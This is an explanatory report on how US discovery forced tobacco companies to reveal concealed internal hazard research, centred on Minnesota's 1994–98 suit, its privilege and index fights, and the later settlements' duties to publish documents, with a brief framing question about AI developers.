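# How lawsuits bring concealed corporate hazard research to light, and whether they would reach AI developers

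## What is discovery, and how does it expose a company's private research?

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can order each side to hand over documents, answer written questions and testify under oath. In the United States, it comes before trial and gives the other side broad access to a defendant's files. Internal hazard research is a company's own studies, data or expert judgements about the harm its product may do. Much of what outsiders know about such research in the tobacco, chemical and drug industries comes from documents that companies handed over in discovery. Whether discovery would also reach the safety tests that AI developers run on their own models is a newer question.

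The best-known example comes from tobacco. On July 17, 1963, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it (long excerpts in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*). On April 14, 1994, the heads of the big tobacco companies told a House hearing the opposite (Washington Post Magazine, 1999). Thomas Sandefur, Brown & Williamson's chief executive, said, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive" (transcript quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*).

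The memo first came out through a leak, a few weeks after that hearing, but discovery brought out far more of the company's files. Brown & Williamson produced more than four million pages in Minnesota's suit, compared with 1,350 in all its litigation before 1994. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), who had gone through the company's files as trial lawyers for the State of Minnesota, cite the memo by its page number in those files in *Decades of Deceit*.

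### A lawsuit in order

A US civil suit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and which law it broke. The plaintiff has no right to the defendant's files yet, and has to write from medical records, published science and whatever has leaked. (A plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury, suffered or imminent.)

The defendant usually replies with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a valid claim. Since the Supreme Court's rulings in *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), those facts must make the claim plausible. According to Zambrano's *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), the Court raised the bar largely because it worried about the cost of discovery. This is a problem for anyone suing over concealed research, because the documents that would make the claim plausible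 are often ones the plaintiff can demand only after the claim survives the motion.

If the suit does survive, the plaintiff serves document requests. Minnesota, for instance, asked for documents on the properties and effects of nicotine. In federal court, Rule 26 (reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 26*) lets a party obtain any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. State courts have their own rules.

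Material is relevant if it bears on something the parties dispute. In a lung cancer suit, that would include a cigarette maker's animal experiments but not its cafeteria contracts. Proportionality means the search must be worth its burden. A judge might order a company to search the mailboxes of ten toxicologists but not those of all forty thousand employees. Under the rule, the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor should favour plaintiffs in a hazard case, because only the company has the studies. But Moss (2009) objected that the comparison is impossible, because the judge must weigh the cost of the evidence against its value before anyone has gathered it. A 2015 amendment nevertheless made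 proportionality part of the definition of what parties may request.

The company's lawyers now collect the files and decide what to hold back. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, such as an executive's letter asking counsel whether a warning label would help in court. Forwarding a toxicology report to the legal department does not make it privileged. Documents like the Yeaman memo, in which a lawyer discusses pharmacology, public relations and litigation risk within a few pages, are harder to classify. Brown & Williamson claimed privilege over the leaked papers, according to *Tobacco Company Kept Studies Quiet* (1994), a New York Times report that ran in The Roanoke Times. A client who used the lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud loses the privilege.

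Work product is material prepared because of expected litigation, and it is only partly protected from discovery. The other side can get factual material if it shows a substantial need for it and could not get the equivalent without undue hardship, but it will almost never get a lawyer's notes on the weak points of a coming trial. The tobacco companies claimed this protection for indexes their lawyers had compiled of company documents. The Minnesota judge ordered them to hand over the facts in the indexes, such as dates and authors, but let them black out anything that reflected the lawyers' thinking.

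The company must list any documents it withholds as privileged in a privilege log, which typically gives each document's date, author, recipients and the ground for withholding it. The plaintiff learns from the log which documents exist and can challenge the withholding with a motion to compel, which asks the judge to overrule an objection and order the company to produce the material. Objections can be very weak. In Minnesota, Ciresi and colleagues write, the tobacco industry's lawyers professed not to know what the words "addictive" and "safer cigarettes" meant.

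A company's documents reach the opposing lawyers when the company produces them, voluntarily or under compulsion. The lawyers then take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before trial. They can show a memo to the person who wrote it and ask who else read it and what happened next.

When many people sue over one product in federal courts, a panel of judges can send the cases to a single judge for this pretrial work, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. If three thousand patients in forty states sue the maker of one drug, the company searches its files once, and the plaintiffs' firms can split the costs and the work of reading the documents.

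### When the public gets to read it

None of these steps makes the documents public. Federal rules forbid the parties to file discovery material with the court until they use it in the case or the judge orders them to file it, so the documents only pass from one side's lawyers to the other's. The receiving lawyers may show them to a reporter or a regulator unless a protective order limits who may see the documents and how they may use them. A common kind of order would let a plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses read a company's safety studies but not share them with anyone else, including the lawyer of the next injured customer.

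The usual way for a document produced in discovery to become public is for a party to attach it to a court filing, for example to show that there is enough evidence to go to trial, or to show it to a jury. Even then, the judge may seal it, which keeps it out of the public record.

Most suits settle, many of them before any of this happens. The documents then stay confidential under the protective order unless the settlement provides for publication. Minnesota's settlement did, by keeping open two depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, that together held about thirty-five million pages from the whole industry.

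### Why plaintiffs pay for the search

A search of this size makes sense because a company's private knowledge can matter in court. A manufacturer has a duty to warn buyers of dangers it knew about or should have foreseen. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, which went to trial in 1960, a jury rejected a smoker's claim, and the appeals court upheld the verdict on the principle that a manufacturer does not insure buyers "against the unknowable". Reynolds already had in its files a 1953 survey in which its scientist Claude Teague concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues are sure that the industry's hidden documents would have changed the verdict, but they may be too confident. The trial judge thought the jury had not believed that smoking caused this particular man's cancer, and a survey of the literature could have only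 partly answered that doubt.

Knowledge matters even more in a fraud claim, where the plaintiff has to show that the defendant knew its statement was false or did not care whether it was true. It can also lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish wilful or reckless conduct. In 1970 David Hardy, one of the tobacco industry's outside lawyers, warned Brown & Williamson that proof of "actual knowledge" could support punitive damages, and that such proof would have a "devastating" psychological effect on judge and jury.

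Plaintiffs' lawyers in injury cases commonly work for a share of whatever they recover, so finding one such document can bring in a fee that covers years of reading. But a firm can run out of money before then. The firm behind the leading New Jersey tobacco cases asked to withdraw in 1993, after ten years, citing the financial drain.

American rules make the gamble possible. The drafters of the 1938 Federal Rules deliberately gave the parties what their main author, Edson Sunderland, called "almost unlimited discovery", and the side that produces the documents normally bears the cost of finding them. Zambrano contrasts this with other common law countries, where a party must plead its case more specifically, has less time, and can demand a narrower class of documents. In civil law countries the judge runs the fact-finding, and the parties can neither make sweeping requests nor take depositions.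 Part of the explanation is that Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce statutes on employment, competition, civil rights and the environment, work that many other countries leave to officials. Plaintiffs who do an official's job need something like an official's powers. (Most American suits never come near these extremes. More than half involve little or no discovery.)

### Leaks, whistleblowers, Congress and regulators

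Company secrets also come out in other ways that people easily confuse with discovery. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, took the Yeaman memo along with other papers. Glantz (1996), in *Stubbing out the truth*, describes how 4,000 pages of company documents arrived at his university office on May 12, 1994, with "Mr Butts" as the only return address. Leaks can reveal a great deal without a court order. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents*, a 1995 analysis in the medical journal JAMA, drew on material from an anonymous source, Congress and a former executive's private papers, none of it obtained by court order. But whoever leaks documents chooses which ones to include, and nobody has to supply the rest. In discovery, the company must produce everything that answers the request, and a judge can enforce that duty.

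A whistleblower is an insider who reports what they know, usually to an official or a journalist. William Farone, who had been a top scientist at Philip Morris for eight years, watched the 1994 hearing from home and knew the executives' answers were wrong. Someone like Farone can explain what a study meant and who stopped it, but proving this may still require the documents, which the employer keeps.

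Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony even if no one has sued. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this power in 2020, as *House Rules* (2022) recounts. Committees have long maintained that they need not honour attorney-client privilege, and King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* quotes instructions to that effect from a 2025 House subpoena. In *DC Circuit Undercuts Congress's Subpoena Power*, Loeb, Manners-Weber and Mather (2026) read a more recent appeals court decision, *United States v. Navarro*, as favouring subpoena recipients. A committee also has to want the documents, and it may lose interest after an election.

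Regulators have the strongest tools for obtaining company records. An agency can demand records before any suit exists, and courts allow it the "fishing expeditions" that they refuse to private plaintiffs. In one labour case, a court enforced demands on McDonald's that the company said would cost it over $1 million, although its liability could not exceed $50,000. But an agency can use these powers only within its jurisdiction, and in early 1994 the Food and Drug Administration had only just said that it would consider regulating cigarettes.

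### What discovery adds, and what it costs

Regulators often do not know what to ask for. *When All Else Fails* (Wagner, 2006) argues that injury suits are sometimes the only way to make products safer when the manufacturer conceals the information needed to judge the risk. The events of 1963 fit this argument closely. Two weeks before the memo, Yeaman sent a cable calling it "undesirable" to submit the company's new research to the Surgeon General (reproduced in Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3*). The Surgeon General's 1964 report found too little evidence to decide whether nicotine was addictive, and the office did not declare it addictive until 1988.

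Published research gives some idea of how much outsiders depend on lawsuits for internal company documents. In *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, Dong and Gagnon (2025) searched 28 databases for peer-reviewed work that used such documents to study the chemical industry's influence. Of the 18 papers that met their criteria, 15 used documents first obtained through litigation and seven used leaked memos, with some using both. These counts show where scholars get their documents, not how much hidden research lawsuits uncover. Half of the papers concern one company, Monsanto, and a few very large cases seem to have supplied most of the material.

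Zambrano goes further and treats discovery as a form of regulation, a privately run counterpart to an agency's subpoena. Its effects can spread well beyond the case. Disney won a 2005 shareholder suit over a $140 million payout to a departing executive, but documents disclosed in the case led Disney and several of its peers to overhaul how their boards worked. Zambrano limits the theory to statutes that Congress left to private enforcement, and uses injury suits, the kind that exposed the tobacco files, only as illustrations. He does not claim that the current amount of discovery is right.

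The main objection to discovery is its cost. The Institute for Legal Reform's *The Centre Cannot Hold* (2010), a business lobby's brief for reform, calls the system "badly dysfunctional" and accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of routinely burying defendants in expensive requests. *Discovery Cost Shifting*, in the legal journal Judicature, argues more carefully that a party that does not pay for a search has little reason to ask whether it is worth the money. In the surveys Zambrano collects, which cover federal cases of all kinds, defendants' median spending on discovery was 3.3% of the amount in dispute, and fewer than one case in twenty had high costs. Those figures don't settle much here, because suits over concealed hazards belong largely to the expensive minority. Lahav (2018), in *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*, replies that critics count the private costs and seldom the public benefits,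 but concedes that reliable evidence about discovery is very limited.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt the value of product liability as a whole. They note that getting one dollar to an injured customer through the courts takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. They think product liability is hardest to justify for products where market forces and regulation already work fairly well. That condition matters for hazard research because buyers and regulators can respond only to dangers they know about, and in 1964 neither had seen what was in Brown & Williamson's files.

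## How did Minnesota obtain the tobacco industry's files?

Smokers began suing the big cigarette makers in March 1954, and for the next forty years the companies paid them nothing and kept nearly all their internal papers secret. In August 1994 the State of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued to recover what they had spent treating smokers. By the time the case settled in May 1998, the companies had handed over about 35 million pages.

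Ciresi and colleagues, who write as the winning side's lawyers, give the fullest account. McDermott (2002), a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, covers the same events in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine*. The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree sharply about whether it was fair.

### Forty years of failed suits

The suits of the 1950s followed the first studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. They turned on whether smoking caused the disease and whether the companies could have foreseen it. The companies' files held evidence on both points, but they produced virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, according to Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. (Roberta Walburn, one of Minnesota's lawyers, ran much of the fight over documents.)

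When smokers sued again in the 1980s, cigarette packs carried a federal warning, and the companies argued that everybody knew the risk and smokers had chosen it freely. Proof of addiction would have badly weakened that defence. In a 1980 memo that no plaintiff saw until Minnesota obtained it, a Tobacco Institute employee wrote that the industry's own lawyers considered addiction "the most potent weapon" a smoker's lawyer could have.

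The companies won largely by making the suits too expensive for plaintiffs. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that they had won by making the other side spend all of its money. Ciresi and colleagues quote two plaintiffs' lawyers who said the companies resisted every request until a judge ordered them to comply. The lawyers said the companies also got confidentiality orders attached to whatever they produced, so each new smoker's lawyer had to start from nothing, and took dozens of depositions across the country, many from trivial witnesses in the last days before trial. When Walburn read the court files of old cases, she repeatedly found document requests and a few motions, with nothing after them.

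*Cipollone v. Liggett*, a New Jersey case, was the first to obtain a meaningful number of documents. Walburn estimates that it and other injury suits of the 1980s produced about 1.7 million pages. Marc Edell, the plaintiff's lawyer in *Cipollone*, had to read documents in the defence lawyers' offices, a few boxes at a time, and found it hard to keep track of what he had already seen.

In a companion case, *Haines v. Liggett*, Edell's side sought papers the companies had withheld as privileged. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc., et al*, a magistrate reviewed the papers and agreed with the companies. The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, overruled the magistrate in 1992 and found enough evidence of fraud to lift the privilege. His opinion, *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* (Sarokin, 1992), opened by criticizing businesses that choose "money over morality" and suggested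 that the tobacco industry might be the king of concealment. An appeals court vacated the order because he had violated the statute on magistrates, and removed him from the case because of his introduction. Edell's firm then asked to withdraw before the courts had settled the privilege claims.

In 1994, Merrell Williams leaked Brown & Williamson papers that described lawyers encouraging research that kept the question of smoking's health effects open and suppressing research that might settle it. McDermott stresses that Williams tried to extort money from the company, defied a Kentucky injunction by giving copies to lawyers who were suing it, and later received a job, a house loan and help buying a boat from lawyers he worked with. The leak was also useful to Minnesota because Williams had been paid to sort and categorise company documents, which meant that somebody in the industry was organising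 its files.

### Asking for the rest

The companies offered Minnesota everything they had already produced in other cases. Minnesota refused, although many lawyers thought the New Jersey papers and the leak were enough.

Minnesota's case was better suited to a long search than individual smokers' cases had been. Its claims covered what the companies had done and told the public over four decades, so internal papers from that whole period were relevant. The plaintiffs' law firm had also agreed to work essentially for a share of the recovery. Walburn recalls in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Transcript—Roberta Walburn* (2023) that the firm was still badly outnumbered. About ten lawyers formed the core of her team, while the companies had more than thirty-five law firms in Minnesota alone. Philip Morris said in court that it was spending $1.2 million a week on tobacco litigation.

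Minnesota's first requests covered about a hundred categories of documents. The companies objected and produced no documents. Minnesota then brought motions to compel at monthly hearings before Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick of the Ramsey County District Court, usually limiting itself to the ten or so that mattered most. On Edell's advice, it also asked for a depository under a neutral administrator, so that people would no longer have to read the industry's documents in the offices of the industry's lawyers.

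The page counts give some idea of how much the refusal achieved. Brown & Williamson went from 1,350 pages to more than four million, Philip Morris from about 140,000 to more than six million, and Brown & Williamson's British affiliates, the BAT Group, from none to several million. Much of this material was useless (Walburn remembers thousands of pages about the tobacco beetle), and her team copied only one or two percent of the documents in the Minneapolis depository.

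### The index fight

There were too many documents to read without an index. Minnesota's lawyers reasoned that an industry with so much money and forty years of lawsuits behind it must have made one, and in March 1995 they got a court order requiring each side to hand over any indexes it already had.

Philip Morris's lead lawyer said there were no indexes to the documents. Roberta Walburn, a lawyer for Minnesota, called him every week to ask again, and he told her she sounded like a broken record. At a small meeting, she noticed another company lawyer smirking and asked what was so funny, and he said they had databases, not indexes.

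Judge Fitzpatrick also ordered the companies to produce their databases. The companies argued first that the databases were protected as work product, and then that they were too large for the judge to inspect. R.J. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its database.

Fitzpatrick assessed whether Minnesota could do without the indexes by estimating how long it would take to go through the documents without them. At the time, the companies expected to produce nine million pages. Five lawyers, each reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need about nine years. This estimate persuaded him to order the companies to hand over the indexes' factual entries. The dispute lasted sixteen months and took eight orders from Fitzpatrick. The companies' appeals failed at every level, up to the US Supreme Court.

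With the indexes, Minnesota could look up everything a particular scientist had written or see who had received a particular memo. It could also learn the terms the companies used. Its requests about marketing to children had produced little because the companies' files called children "young adults".

McDermott objects that the companies had put hundreds of thousands of hours into these databases and that their opponents got them free. Both points are true, and such an order is unusual. But without it, the plaintiffs would have had to build a second catalogue of the same papers, and the order excluded the parts that would have revealed what the industry's lawyers thought of the papers.

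### Files held elsewhere

Some of the most important research took place abroad, at INBIFO, a Philip Morris laboratory in Cologne. A senior Philip Morris officer described the city as suitable for "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". The company's head of research and development wrote that it had taken great pains to avoid written contact with the laboratory. A handwritten note by Thomas Osdene, another research official, contained instructions to ship papers there and destroy others.

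Well into discovery, Minnesota learned that Philip Morris had not produced all of its foreign affiliates' relevant papers. The company argued that the affiliates were separate corporations and not parties to the suit. But a party generally has to produce documents it controls, wherever they are, and courts often treat the papers of a subsidiary or sister company as under that party's control. In March 1997 Fitzpatrick called the failure to search the affiliates "an egregious attempt to hide information" and ordered Philip Morris to produce the papers.

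American Tobacco, which Brown & Williamson had bought in 1995, resisted longer. In May 1997 and again in June, Judge Fitzpatrick ordered it to produce missing papers held by its predecessor company, former affiliates and national law firm. When its appeals failed and it still had not complied, he struck its privilege claims over some of the documents and imposed a $100,000 penalty. The company never fully complied, and at the end of the trial he told the jurors they could assume the missing research would have hurt its case. When the parties settled two days later, he imposed a further $400,000 penalty.

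The fines totaled about what Philip Morris alone was spending on litigation every three days. The jury instruction could have been much more serious, but the case settled before the jury could act on it.

### Research under the lawyers' control

The hardest documents to get were the ones the companies called privileged, and many of those were about science. The way the industry paid for research helps explain why.

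In January 1954 the companies announced a joint research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised that independent scientists would guide it. A board of scientists chose many of its grants. But the council also paid for "special projects". According to the Eastern District of New York's *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1996), the companies picked these on their lawyers' advice, and the scientific board took no part. Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers, said the purpose was to fund work that might help in lawsuits or congressional hearings.

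Some other projects never went through the council. According to one of Liggett's papers, the council's scientific director would review a proposal, and if he did not like it, it became a "lawyers' special project". The companies claimed privilege over the results. Ciresi and colleagues say that these projects were for research that might incriminate smoking. The Liggett paper does not establish that, since a director may dislike a proposal for many reasons. However, Sarokin had read a selection of special-projects documents in private, and in the passage PBS reprints he concluded that "potentially adverse results were shielded" under that label.

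The companies also claimed legal privilege over their own scientists' work. In 1955 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote a report called "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies". It cited research estimating that people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had about fifty times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. Forty years later, the company's privilege log omitted the report's title and described it as prepared at the request of the legal department to help with legal advice. Reynolds also withheld more than 2,500 reports by Frank Colby, another of its scientists, on the ground that he was a consultant to its lawyers. Colby said under oath that the smoking and health analysis was mostly "channeled through the lawyers".

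Scientists at the Council for Tobacco Research knew that legal concerns limited its research. In 1978 the chairman of its scientific board suggested renaming it the Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research.

### Breaking the privilege

The companies eventually claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents. R.J. Reynolds withheld more than 19,000 documents on scientific research into smoking and health, about forty percent of its privilege claims. In its log, the company described thousands of them only with phrases such as "scientific research."

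Minnesota waited more than two years before making its main challenge to the industry's privilege claims, because it wanted to use the documents it already had to obtain the rest. It then argued that most of the withheld documents had never been privileged, and that even the privileged ones had lost their protection under the crime-fraud exception.

On May 9, 1997, Fitzpatrick accepted both in principle. On science, he reasoned that a manufacturer has to keep up with the dangers of its product and warn customers about them, whether or not anyone is suing. Safety research is therefore part of its ordinary business, and sending the results to a lawyer does not turn them into legal advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* reported that he also objected to companies advertising the research they liked while claiming privilege for research that pointed the other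 way.

The crime-fraud exception required more steps. Minnesota first had to give the judge good reason to believe that reviewing the documents privately might reveal a fraud. It then had to make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to support the accusation if nobody rebutted it. The companies got a chance to rebut it, and after that any document closely related to the fraud would lose its protection. Minnesota alleged that the companies committed fraud by promising the public honest research, then denying or playing down what they knew, with lawyers helping to hide the evidence.

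The companies argued that Minnesota had to prove every element of fraud, including that people had relied on the false statements. A minority of courts require that, but Fitzpatrick did not. He cautioned that he had not found that anyone had actually committed a crime or fraud.

#### Twelve categories

The judge still had to decide which documents to release, and he worked out what it would cost to check them individually. At the time the companies were withholding about 150,000. Five minutes each came to 750,000 minutes, or 12,500 hours. At 2,000 hours a year that is 6.25 years of one lawyer's working life, before anyone had argued about a single document. (At the later count of 230,000, the same sum gives more than nine years.)

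The companies proposed starting with about twenty documents and seeing what happened. Fitzpatrick decided to sort everything into categories and rule on each category from a sample. The companies declined to suggest any categories, so he used Minnesota's:

1. documents that other courts had already found unprivileged
2. documents with no sign that a lawyer wrote or received them
3. scientific research on smoking and health
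4. lawyers' involvement in smoking and health, in three parts, one of them for special projects
5. public statements
6. cigarette ingredients and design
7. people under 18
8. advertising and marketing
9. document destruction and discovery
10. government regulation and warning labels
11. environmental compliance and patents
12. everything else

Mark Gehan, a St. Paul lawyer, did the sampling. Fitzpatrick had appointed him special master, a person who does part of a judge's work in a case. Gehan began with about 2,000 documents from Liggett, which had settled that spring and given up its privilege. The other companies objected that the papers belonged to a joint defence, and in *Report of Special Master* Gehan agreed that no single member could waive that protection. He then examined the papers on their merits, after a three-day hearing in July 1997. The companies presented part of their case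 at that hearing without Minnesota's lawyers in the room.

Gehan found that industry lawyers had played a leading role in directing and suppressing research. He reasoned that the records of safety projects would have been open to discovery if research directors had chosen the projects, and that having lawyers choose them made no difference. His fraud finding did not cover grants approved by the council's scientific board. He recommended releasing 834 of the Liggett documents, and in December Fitzpatrick agreed. A congressional committee had subpoenaed the same papers, and its chairman put most of them online.

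The other companies' documents took longer. Gehan told the companies in advance which documents he had drawn at random, and they promptly withdrew their privilege claims over many of them. He kept those documents in the sample because removing them would have distorted it. Minnesota also brought new evidence, including signs of a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to do biological research in their own laboratories. R.J. Reynolds had closed its animal laboratory in 1970 and dismissed 26 scientists. The company cited business reasons, but a BAT memo attributed the closure to a complaint from the president of Philip Morris. Gehan concluded that the companies had not rebutted the evidence of an agreement.

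In February 1998, during the trial, he recommended releasing the first, third and fifth categories and the special-projects part of the fourth, about 39,000 documents in all, or roughly one in six of those withheld. The state's appeals courts refused to stop the release, as did the US Supreme Court on April 6, and the companies then handed over the documents. Minnesota had been prepared to finish the trial without them.

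### Was the review fair?

The companies said the procedure denied them due process, and McDermott makes a good case that it was rough. By his figures, Gehan sampled less than half of one percent of the documents. Philip Morris had about three hours to defend 175 documents, some of them forty years old, which left about one minute for each. Because ten defendants shared the same categories, one company's legitimate legal advice could be released if another company had abused the privilege. According to McDermott, Fitzpatrick acknowledged that some properly privileged documents would be disclosed.

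Ciresi and colleagues reply that the companies could call as many witnesses as they liked, but called only one in July and none in October. This is a fair point about the companies' conduct, but more witnesses would not have added many minutes per document.

McDermott prefers the approach of a later federal tobacco case, where the judge let each side challenge up to 500 privilege claims a month. At that rate, challenging every claim in Minnesota would have taken 38 years. The limit works only if the plaintiffs can identify the documents that matter, and thousands of Reynolds's log entries gave them very little information for doing so. Category review may well have been the least bad option once the companies had claimed privilege over so many documents and described them so poorly.

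The companies also said that Fitzpatrick was biased, and that they settled because they could not get a fair trial. According to MPR News' *10 years ago today*, they appealed 18 of his rulings, including his refusal to step aside, and lost every time. Some of those losses do not show that his rulings were correct. The state court of appeals found that the challenge to category review had come too late. The Minnesota Supreme Court called line-by-line review "an impossibility" but said it was not deciding whether the procedure used was proper.

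### What the companies said in private and in public

The documents let outsiders compare, year by year, what people in the industry wrote to each other with what the companies told everyone else. These examples come from the court findings and from Ciresi and colleagues.

| Years | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds surveys the research and finds that clinical data tend to confirm the link with lung cancer. | The companies' "Frank Statement", a newspaper advertisement: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." |
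| 1958–62 | British scientists visit the US industry and report that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer. In 1962 Rodgman calls the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence for them "scant". | The Tobacco Institute, 1962: the industry has a "special responsibility to help science determine the facts". |
| 1970–72 | A Tobacco Institute memo describes a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". | Tobacco Institute advertising: the question about smoking and health "is still a question". A Philip Morris vice president: "If our product is harmful, we'll stop making it." |
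| 1980–83 | BAT staff propose admitting that smoking can cause lung cancer and is addictive. The company does not adopt the proposal. | R.J. Reynolds, on smoking and lung cancer: "It's an open controversy." |
| 1991–95 | An R.J. Reynolds report: "We are basically in the nicotine business." | R.J. Reynolds, answering Minnesota: "It has not been scientifically established that smoking causes any type of cancer." |

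(The date of the "still a question" advertisement is uncertain. Ciresi and colleagues list it under 1972, but Gehan dates what appears to be the same one to December 1970.)

The 1958 report was probably the most useful of these in court, because it covered most of the big companies and showed how early their scientists had reached their conclusions. Minnesota already had it in 1997 and used it as evidence for lifting the privilege.

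The companies accused Minnesota of picking out the worst papers and ignoring the rest, which would be easy to do with thirty-five million pages to choose from. But when they made this complaint to Gehan about the nicotine documents, he noted that they neither disputed the contents nor offered papers of their own to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

When the newly released documents began to appear in court that April, the defence lawyer David Bernick told reporters that what mattered was whether anything in them would have made a real difference to people who smoked, according to the Associated Press. He had a point about the science, since Teague's survey and Rodgman's 1955 report mostly summarised studies that any doctor could have looked up. Even Ciresi and colleagues grant that Rodgman's reports from the 1950s seem fairly innocuous today. But a smoker in 1958 could not have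 looked up the fact that the industry's own scientists found those studies convincing. That would have been worth knowing for anyone who was still smoking because the companies said the question was open.

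## What did the tobacco settlements make the companies publish?

The Minnesota settlement of May 1998 required the tobacco companies to pay for ten years of public access to most of the files they had handed over in the case. Later agreements and court orders required them to put files online, add papers from new lawsuits and keep publishing until September 2021. A university library in San Francisco now keeps the collection.

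### The Minnesota terms

The tobacco companies agreed to pay Minnesota $6.17 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*.

The Minnesota District Court's *Consent Judgment*, a court order whose wording the two sides had negotiated, lifted the protective orders on everything the companies had produced without claiming privilege or the higher of two levels of trade secret protection. That included the privilege logs and the indexes.

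Anyone could read these papers at the Minneapolis depository, which outside administrators ran. The papers would go to the state archives after ten years, or sooner if the state wished. The companies also had 30 days to add any documents they produced in other American smoking and health suits.

Privileged documents stayed closed to the public, as did newly produced documents covered by another court's protective order. The companies got back the documents containing their most sensitive trade secrets, and the Food and Drug Administration received a copy if it promised to protect them. If the companies had claimed privilege over a document and lost, the plaintiffs had 45 days to ask the court for permission to publish it.

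Only the parties to the settlements could enforce these requirements, so a researcher who could not get access to the documents had no right to sue the company.

### Guildford

The second depository, near Guildford in England, held the papers of British American Tobacco (BAT). The judgment required BAT to maintain and operate it for ten years, but set no rules on opening hours, copying or searching.

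*Project History*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Library, describes how hard it was to use BAT's depository. UCSF researchers were among the frustrated visitors. BAT opened the depository in February 1999, almost a year after the one in Minneapolis opened. At first it admitted one organisation at a time, up to six people, for six hours a day. Visitors booked week-long visits through BAT's lawyers and sometimes waited five months for them. The index listed files but not the documents inside them. Visitors had no photocopiers, and BAT took months, sometimes a year, to deliver copies.

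BAT also monitored visitors' movements and telephone use, and once reported internally on a visitor's database searches. Researchers learned this from newer BAT papers, many of which the company had produced in a later American lawsuit and therefore had to place in Minneapolis. *Big tobacco is watching* (Muggli, LeGresley and Hurt, 2004), published in the Lancet, describes the surveillance.

The researchers decided to copy everything. A typical order was a couple of thousand pages a week, and at that rate six million pages would have taken nearly sixty years. In November 2001 a small team ordered about 120,000 pages in one week without choosing among them. The researchers kept the project secret because they feared BAT would obstruct it. By 2004 they had filled in a paper form for each of more than 41,000 files and raised around £2 million from charities and public funders. They put the collection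 online that October.

### Onto the internet

Congress had already put most of the privileged Liggett papers online when Minnesota settled. In November 1998 the big cigarette makers settled with 46 other states in the Master Settlement Agreement. The agreement (Idaho Attorney General, 2018) required each company to run a searchable website of its documents until June 30, 2010. The companies also had to post new productions in smoking and health cases within 45 days. People in other countries could now read the American companies' files without travelling to Minneapolis.

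But the exceptions were wider than Minnesota's, because a company could also withhold "confidential or proprietary business information", which covers far more than trade secrets. And BAT did not put its Guildford papers online.

### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law originally aimed at organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the companies had deceived the public for decades and would probably do so again. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* imposed a new duty to publish, among other remedies.

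This duty was broader than the earlier ones, covering documents and depositions from any American court or administrative case about smoking and health, marketing, addiction or low-tar cigarettes. Each website had to offer 28 searchable fields, such as author, recipient and the case in which the company had produced the document. The companies also had to list the documents they withheld. For each one they called privileged, they had to explain the claim and state whether any court had ever rejected it. They had to review their trade secret claims every three years, because trade secrets lose value as they age.

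The companies appealed for nearly four years. Their duties under the two settlements were due to expire in 2008 and 2010, so the Justice Department and six health groups that had joined the case got them to promise to keep publishing during the appeal. In 2011 Kessler corrected her order, which had ended the duty after ten years instead of the fifteen she intended. The amendment, reprinted in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris* (2011), moved the end date from 2016 to September 1, 2021. BAT escaped the duty because she ruled that same year that her court had no jurisdiction over it under the racketeering law.

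#### The missing 100,000

In March 2011 the companies asked to close the Minneapolis depository. They argued that hardly anyone used it, that it cost them $1 million a year and that their websites would soon hold the same material. The Justice Department replied that the depository was the only independent check on those websites.

Staff at the UCSF library then compared the depository's index with the websites and found more than 100,000 documents that were in Minneapolis but not online. The companies withdrew their request, and the documents went online. It is hard to tell how many of the gaps were deliberate, but nobody could have found them from the websites alone.

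Kessler also dealt with documents kept in a locked room at the depository. The Minnesota settlement had let the companies move documents there from the public shelves if they considered them privileged, confidential or produced by mistake, and they had moved more than 3,000. Once the government and the health groups could challenge these removals, over 2,300 documents returned to public view.

#### Paying for a better index

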